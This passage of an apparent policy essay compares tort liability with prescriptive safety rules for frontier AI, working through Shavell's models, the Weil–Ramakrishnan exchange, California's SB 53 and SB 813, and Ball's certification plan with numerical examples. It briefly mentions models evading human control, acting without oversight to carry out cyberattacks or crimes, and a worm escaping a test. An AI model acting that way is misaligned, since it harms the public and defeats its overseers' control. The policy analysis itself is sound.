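The mixed results above don't settle this argument, because most of the studies measure only whether injuries fell, and few compare the savings with the legal costs. Suppose liability prevents $30 million of injuries a year, victims receive $100 million, and legal costs are another $100 million. Liability then makes the product safer but fails Polinsky and Shavell's test. It would pass if it prevented $110 million of injuries.

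The objection applies less to AI when the person harmed is an outsider rather than a user. As Weil points out, the market protects a chatbot's users better than it protects outsiders, and no American regulator approves frontier models before release. Polinsky and Shavell's two substitutes for liability, market forces and regulation, are therefore both weak when the victim is an outsider. Viscusi (1991) also argues, in *Product and Occupational Liability*, that regulators are better suited than courts to judge a product's design. That is a stronger reason to want a regulator for frontier models than to do without lawsuits in the meantime.

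### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

The harms in these studies were mostly frequent, fairly easy to trace, and small enough for the defendant or its insurer to pay for. An AI agent that sends payments to the wrong accounts causes the same kind of harm. Its developer would receive many claims, and an insurer could adjust the premium each year. We might expect liability to reduce such errors, though perhaps by only a tenth or a fifth.

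Ramakrishnan's example assumes a much larger effect than any of these studies found. In the example, full liability leads the developer to cut the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 2% to 0.1%. If liability cut the risk by only a sixth, as workers' compensation seems to have done for deaths at work, the risk would still be about 1.7%. The comparison is rough, because employers already had other reasons to prevent deaths, and a developer may have unusually cheap precautions available.

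They also tell us little about how a company behaves when the possible harm is far greater than its assets, or when it has never had an accident to learn from. The pollution studies described earlier are only slightly more informative about the first case.

Researchers couldn't fill this gap by waiting for more data. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 serious payment errors a year under one liability rule and 800 under a stricter one. If the errors are independent, about four months of records under each rule would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the stricter rule reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 years of records under each rule to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

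Researchers could instead measure precautions, such as how long developers test a model before releasing it. But more testing wouldn't necessarily make models safer, since Frakes and Gruber found that the extra hospital spending prompted by liability brought patients no measurable benefit.

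## Liability compared with prescriptive safety rules

Studies of workplaces, roads and hospitals can't show whether lawsuits would prevent an AI catastrophe, so the choice between liability and safety rules depends mostly on which problems each can handle. Shavell (1983) compared them on four points in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it might do, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

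He thought society's actual choices were broadly sensible by these tests. Society relies mainly on lawsuits to control ordinary accidents, while governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. It could cause something much like an ordinary accident, such as a chatbot giving one patient bad advice, or create a hazard like those governments regulate, such as by helping someone make a dangerous virus.

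### Who knows more about the risk

A developer usually knows more about its own model than a regulator does, because it has the test results, can see what customers do, and knows which precautions would be cheap. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect large gaps in information and technical skill between frontier companies and whoever regulates them. Liability gives the developer a reason to use what it knows, while a regulator often has to write one rule for companies whose risks it can't tell apart.

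Shavell points out in his later survey that liability also makes use of what victims know. For example, a supplier whose payment went to the wrong account notices without an inspector. Liability does better on the knowledge test for ordinary harms like this one.

It is harder to apply to catastrophes, because no developer has experienced one. Ramakrishnan notes that nobody yet understands well how a model might evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Officials may also know things that developers don't. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers a case in which each company knows its own circumstances and the regulator knows something about the danger that applies to all of them. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a virus. A developer that didn't know this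 would take too little care even if it could pay for all the harm, and a safety rule could correct the mistake.

### Whether the developer can pay, and whether anyone will sue

Any large developer can cover the losses from misdirected payments, but no company could cover those from the worst catastrophes. A regulator can act on expected harm before anything happens, so its rules work even on a company with few assets. For instance, it can order a developer to isolate a test environment, and it can stop the test if the developer refuses.

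Developers are also less likely to be sued for cyberattacks than for a chatbot's bad advice, because victims struggle to trace an attack to a model. Harm spread thinly over many people or several states is hard to litigate too. Even a highly visible catastrophe may not lead to full damages, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues say judges do this when they think enormous or open-ended liability would be unfair. A developer might therefore pay for only part of the damage from a disaster, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

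### What each system costs to run

The legal system spends money on an accident only after it happens, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But when someone sues, it costs about a dollar to get each dollar of compensation to the victim.

Suppose 2,000 companies sell AI agents that handle payments, and errors cost their customers a total of $50 million a year. Inspecting every company, at $100,000 each, would cost $200 million a year, four times the harm. Compensating every customer in full through lawsuits would involve about $50 million a year in legal costs, which is high but still makes liability much cheaper than inspection here.

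Now suppose there are six frontier developers, each with a 0.5% chance per year of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $6 billion a year. Inspecting each developer for $20 million a year would cost $120 million in total, so the inspections would pay for themselves if they prevented 2% of that harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks the government could oversee so few companies without greatly expanding its capacity.

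For ordinary harms, then, all four tests favour liability as long as victims can trace the harm. For catastrophes, two tests favour rules, because those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape being sued, and the test of running costs probably favours rules too. The strongest reason to hesitate about rules is that it is unclear who knows enough to set the right precautions.

### Two ways to set the wrong rule

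Ramakrishnan's three safety regimes illustrate how much a regulator's ignorance could cost society. The basic regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of an accident, the advanced regime costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and the comprehensive regime costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Suppose the developer has $5 billion in assets and nobody is sure whether an accident would cause $2 billion of harm or $200 billion. Under strict liability alone, the developer chooses the basic regime in both cases. The table shows the total cost to society, including precautions and expected harm.

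| Policy | If the harm is $2 billion | If the harm is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $30 million | $2.01 billion |
| Rule requiring the advanced regime | $60 million | $1.05 billion |
| Rule requiring the comprehensive regime | $202 million | $0.4 billion |

If the harm is $2 billion, requiring the comprehensive regime wastes $172 million compared with relying on liability alone. If the harm is $200 billion, that rule saves society $1.61 billion compared with liability alone, and the advanced rule saves $960 million. A legislature should therefore prefer the advanced rule to liability alone if it thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the harm is $200 billion, and require the comprehensive regime if it thinks the chance is above about 18%.

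These thresholds are low because a rule that is too strict wastes much less money in this example than one that is too lax. That could change if the strict rule also kept useful products off the market. Suppose complying with the comprehensive rule meant giving up a product worth another $1 billion to the public. The legislature would then need to be about 66% sure of the larger harm, instead of about 10%, before it preferred that rule to liability alone.

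The example also assumes a developer with few assets. We saw earlier that a developer with more than $37.5 billion in assets would choose the comprehensive regime without a rule if it recognised the danger and expected to pay damages up to the limit of its assets. For the richest developers, a rule matters more as protection against excessive optimism or a disaster that causes more than $200 billion in harm.

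### A minimum rule with liability above it

Legislatures can combine liability with safety rules. In Shavell's model, a company must meet the regulator's minimum standard and still pay for any harm it causes. The regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets the same minimum for all of them.

Suppose a company has assets A, and victims sue with probability q when it causes harm h. Under strict liability alone, the company chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, A), where p(x) is the probability that it causes the harm and min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. This gives it too little reason to be careful if q is less than 1 or A is less than h. If the regulator also requires every company to spend at least s, the company spends s or what it would spend under liability alone, whichever is larger.

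Suppose again that the probability of an accident is $200,000 divided by x. One developer's model could do $2 billion of harm and another's could do $98 billion. Both could pay in full, but each has only a one-in-four chance of being sued. The totals below include what both developers spend on precautions and the expected harm.

| Policy | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Total cost to society |
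|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $20 million | $140 million | $320 million |
| Liability alone | $10 million | $70 million | $400 million |
| Rule alone, requiring $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Liability and a $20 million minimum | $20 million | $70 million | $390 million |

A rule alone should require $100 million, the right amount for the average danger. This is five times what the low-risk developer should spend and well below what the high-risk developer should. With liability in place, the regulator can lower the minimum to $20 million, because the threat of damages already leads the high-risk developer to spend $70 million. The combination beats either policy alone, though by only $10 million in this example.

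The result changes if both developers have only $5 billion. Liability would then lead the high-risk developer to spend about $16 million, so with a $20 million minimum it would spend $20 million, and the total cost would rise to $1.04 billion. The regulator should return to requiring $100 million, which lowers the total to $400 million, and liability no longer adds any precautions. Shavell proved generally that using both policies is better than using either alone when liability is weak but still strong enough to make some companies exceed the minimum, and that precautions depend entirely on rules when liability is weaker than that. If every company could pay damages in full and would always be sued, liability alone would be enough.

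So the minimum safety standard for frontier developers should be strict about precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet. It can be looser about errors that hurt identifiable people, because liability will usually push developers beyond the minimum. This is a better guide than a general preference for rules or for liability, but it assumes that the regulator can enforce its standard and has a fair idea of the range of dangers.

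### The 2024 exchange

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung took roughly this position in May 2024. They thought that rules should be the main way to ensure safety but that liability would still be useful even with a strong regulator. Courts can consider new facts in each case, while an agency may be slow to update its rules. An industry may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, although companies have long lobbied legislatures to restrict lawsuits.

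They also expected liability to make developers more likely to obey the rules. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a required test. The fine is $20 million, but officials catch only one violation in five, so the expected fine is $4 million and the developer skips the test. If skipping it also adds $3 million to the damages the developer expects to pay, obeying becomes cheaper.

Weil replied that August that liability should come first and rules should fill the gaps. He argued that for any given reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability. An agency would have to estimate the danger and the costs and benefits of each rule. Even a capable agency would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and a few might do no good. The clearly worthwhile rules would mostly require steps that developers would take anyway if they expected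 to pay for the harm they caused.

That last step works for harms that a developer can pay for. In the three-regime example, the advanced regime is clearly worthwhile for a $200 billion catastrophe, but the developer with $5 billion doesn't adopt it unless a rule requires it. Weil would address this by adding punitive damages for near misses, but those damages would have to fall within the constitutional limits described earlier, and they would work only for catastrophes that have near misses.

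He also argued that regulators are good at spreading established safety practices but bad at making companies look for new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe no matter how capable they become, so he thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some capability level could guarantee safety. This is true, but a rule can be worth having without guaranteeing safety. Requiring the advanced regime cuts the total cost to society almost in half, even though it still leaves a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

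Weil also objected to using the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI, because it limits nuclear reactor operators' liability. He added that the safety rules that came with it had almost entirely stopped the growth of nuclear energy. He argued that, unlike with reactors, officials don't know how to make frontier AI safe, so its developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Van der Merwe and colleagues had mentioned the act mainly as an example of how legislatures can change liability law, so the two sides disagreed less here than his reply suggested.

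The difference between liability and prescriptive rules was also narrower in practice. Under Weil's insurance requirement, a developer could not deploy a model unless it bought a policy or showed that it had enough capital of its own. He admits that this is partly regulation. It works like advance approval, except that insurers and investors decide instead of officials.

### What Weil would leave to other policies

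Liability doesn't fund safety research that benefits everyone. In *The limits of liability*, Weil describes such research as a public good, meaning that one company can use a discovery without using it up and can't easily stop others from using it too. Markets tend to produce too little of such goods.

Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would reduce the expected damages of each of five developers by $20 million. The project is worth $100 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Strict liability gives each developer a reason to want the discovery, but each would rather wait for somebody else to make it. Weil would use prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy to support such research. His claim that liability encourages developers to invent safer methods therefore applies mainly to methods whose benefits they can keep largely to themselves.

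Weil gives other examples of harm that liability can't address. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese laboratories learn enough from them to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Meta contributed to the danger, but Weil says no court could plausibly hold it responsible, so he thinks some direct regulation of open releases may be necessary. He would also consider security rules, combined with government help, because a private company may be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, however much liability it would face for the theft.

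Strict liability in one country might also lead developers to move elsewhere. People they injured could still sue at home, but they would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would sign one. Most national safety rules are also weak against developers who move abroad. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials care more about votes than damages, so liability would do little to restrain a government that took over the main AI laboratories or used AI itself.

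### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In September 2024, four months after his article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed safety rules might be premature, because experts still understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared.

By 2026 Ramakrishnan was calling for regulation in advance of harm. He says that understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage but that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". One of his examples is a model that Anthropic says found thousands of serious weaknesses across every major operating system and web browser. He concludes that relying mainly on lawsuits and penalties after the fact will become harder and harder to defend.

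This fits Shavell's analysis. As the possible harm grows relative to developers' assets, liability covers a smaller share of it, and the case for rules gets stronger even if courts work as well as before. But only half of Ramakrishnan's original argument has changed. If experts still understand little about safety, officials will still find it hard to choose the right precautions.

That may be why he puts so much emphasis on investigating the risks. Lawsuits discourage developers from doing so, but officials can require it without already knowing what developers will find. The lightest regulation he describes would make developers disclose how they train and test their models and report dangerous capabilities. The strictest would have the government supervise developers as closely as it supervises nuclear power. A legislature could start with disclosure and add specific precautions as the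 evidence improved.

### Statutes in California and New York

California made a similar shift from liability towards disclosure. Its first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, focused on making companies liable for harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said the second was more about transparency.

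SB 53 requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar provision about crimes. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against such behaviour and disclose their precautions against misuse.

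Schwarcz and Wolff report that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In the three-regime example, moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs a developer $150 million and lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which would reduce its expected penalties by only $4,000.

So SB 53 can't replace liability as a financial incentive. It also hasn't ended ordinary lawsuits, since families were still suing OpenAI in California courts in 2026. Schwarcz and Wolff support the law because reports on incidents and safeguards would help insurers and governments learn what works. They think the United States would know much more about cyberattacks if it had made companies report them twenty years earlier. They admit that regulators would have as much trouble as insurers choosing which AI safeguards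 to require.

Disclosure can still make liability work better. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If developers have a duty to publish a safety protocol, a jury can compare the protocol with what the developer did, though it must still decide which precautions were reasonable. If a developer had promised to run dangerous tests on isolated machines and then connected one to the internet, the victims would have a much easier case. But a developer can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less in its protocol.

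Legislatures could set more specific legal duties. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to test models for misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, install reasonably effective safeguards, and protect the weights of high-risk models from theft. A developer that ignored one of these duties could face a penalty as well as a negligence suit, in which its carelessness would be fairly easy to prove.

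### When obeying the rules should protect a developer

A developer that obeys every safety rule may still cause harm. If it is sued, courts by default treat its compliance as evidence of reasonable care but don't dismiss the case because of it. Some people want compliance to block such suits, so that developers don't have to satisfy a regulator and then defend the same decision before a jury.

Suppose the law requires the advanced regime and the possible harm is $200 billion. As before, a strictly liable developer with $40 billion would go further and adopt the comprehensive regime. If compliance were a complete defence, this developer would stop at the advanced regime, and the total cost to society would rise from $0.4 billion to $1.05 billion. A developer with $5 billion would stop at the advanced regime with or without the defence, but with it, victims would lose their claim to the developer's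 $5 billion.

A defence is therefore most harmful where liability would otherwise have worked. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that it would freeze safety practices at the level the rules required, just when knowledge in the field is growing quickly. They particularly oppose a broad, unconditional shield like the one Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites for what their users post.

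The best argument for a compliance defence is that courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from activities that benefit society. Suppose a careful developer expects to earn $60 million from a medical model that is worth another $500 million to patients. If it expects juries to award $80 million against it by mistake, it won't release the model. A compliance defence would make the release worthwhile. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes rule out liability entirely and at other times only reduce the damages.

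Treating compliance with a safety rule as a complete defence to liability makes sense when the rule already requires nearly all worthwhile precautions, officials can check that companies follow it, and courts would often misjudge which precautions are needed. Some established medical uses of AI may eventually meet these conditions. Frontier models don't meet them now, because nobody could write a list of sufficient precautions. Compliance with a disclosure law would be an especially poor defence, since a developer could publish a weak safety plan, follow it exactly and avoid liability.

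### Certification in exchange for protection from suit

Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version of this trade. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Other developers could remain under the present system.

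Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Rules often apply to models above a certain size, but many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to further work after the initial training. Companies also update their models almost every week. He would therefore have the private bodies examine the whole company, including its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. These bodies could also pass safety information between competitors who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Sharing this information would help with the public good problem that Weil describes, although somebody would still have to pay for the research.

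The protection in Ball's plan covers misuse by customers, so it wouldn't apply to a worm that escaped from the developer's own test. The plan also leaves civil rights and consumer protection laws alone, so states could still bring suits like the one Texas has filed against OpenAI. But customer misuse could be hard to distinguish from a fault in the model. OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, while his parents blame the way ChatGPT responded to him.

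Competition between certifiers could also lower standards. If a strict certifier demands $50 million of precautions and a lax one demands $10 million, and both offer the same protection, developers will choose the lax one. Cyber insurers faced similar pressure to relax their security checks. But an insurer loses money when a customer causes harm, whereas a certifier might lose nothing unless the government punished it. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would work only if officials could recognise a bad certifier, which would take some of the expertise that he doubts a central regulator would have.

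California's legislature considered a similar trade in SB 813. The version introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence to some injury suits, but legislators often rewrite such provisions, so the law signed in September 2026 may have changed or dropped it.

It is also hard to set the right standard for a voluntary scheme. Suppose certification requires the advanced regime and protects a developer from all liability for a $200 billion catastrophe, which is more protection than Ball proposes. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion expects to pay $60 million in total for the basic regime and damages. Certification costs it $50 million, so it joins and becomes safer. The developer with $40 billion expects to pay $240 million in total for the comprehensive regime and damages, so it also joins, but it becomes more dangerous because it drops to the advanced regime.

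Requiring the comprehensive regime would fix the second problem but not the first. The richer developer would join for $200 million and stay as safe as before. The poorer one would refuse, because staying out costs it only $60 million. Under present negligence law, both would probably gain less from protection, so the scheme could require even less of them. A compulsory minimum doesn't have this limit, because developers can't opt out of it.
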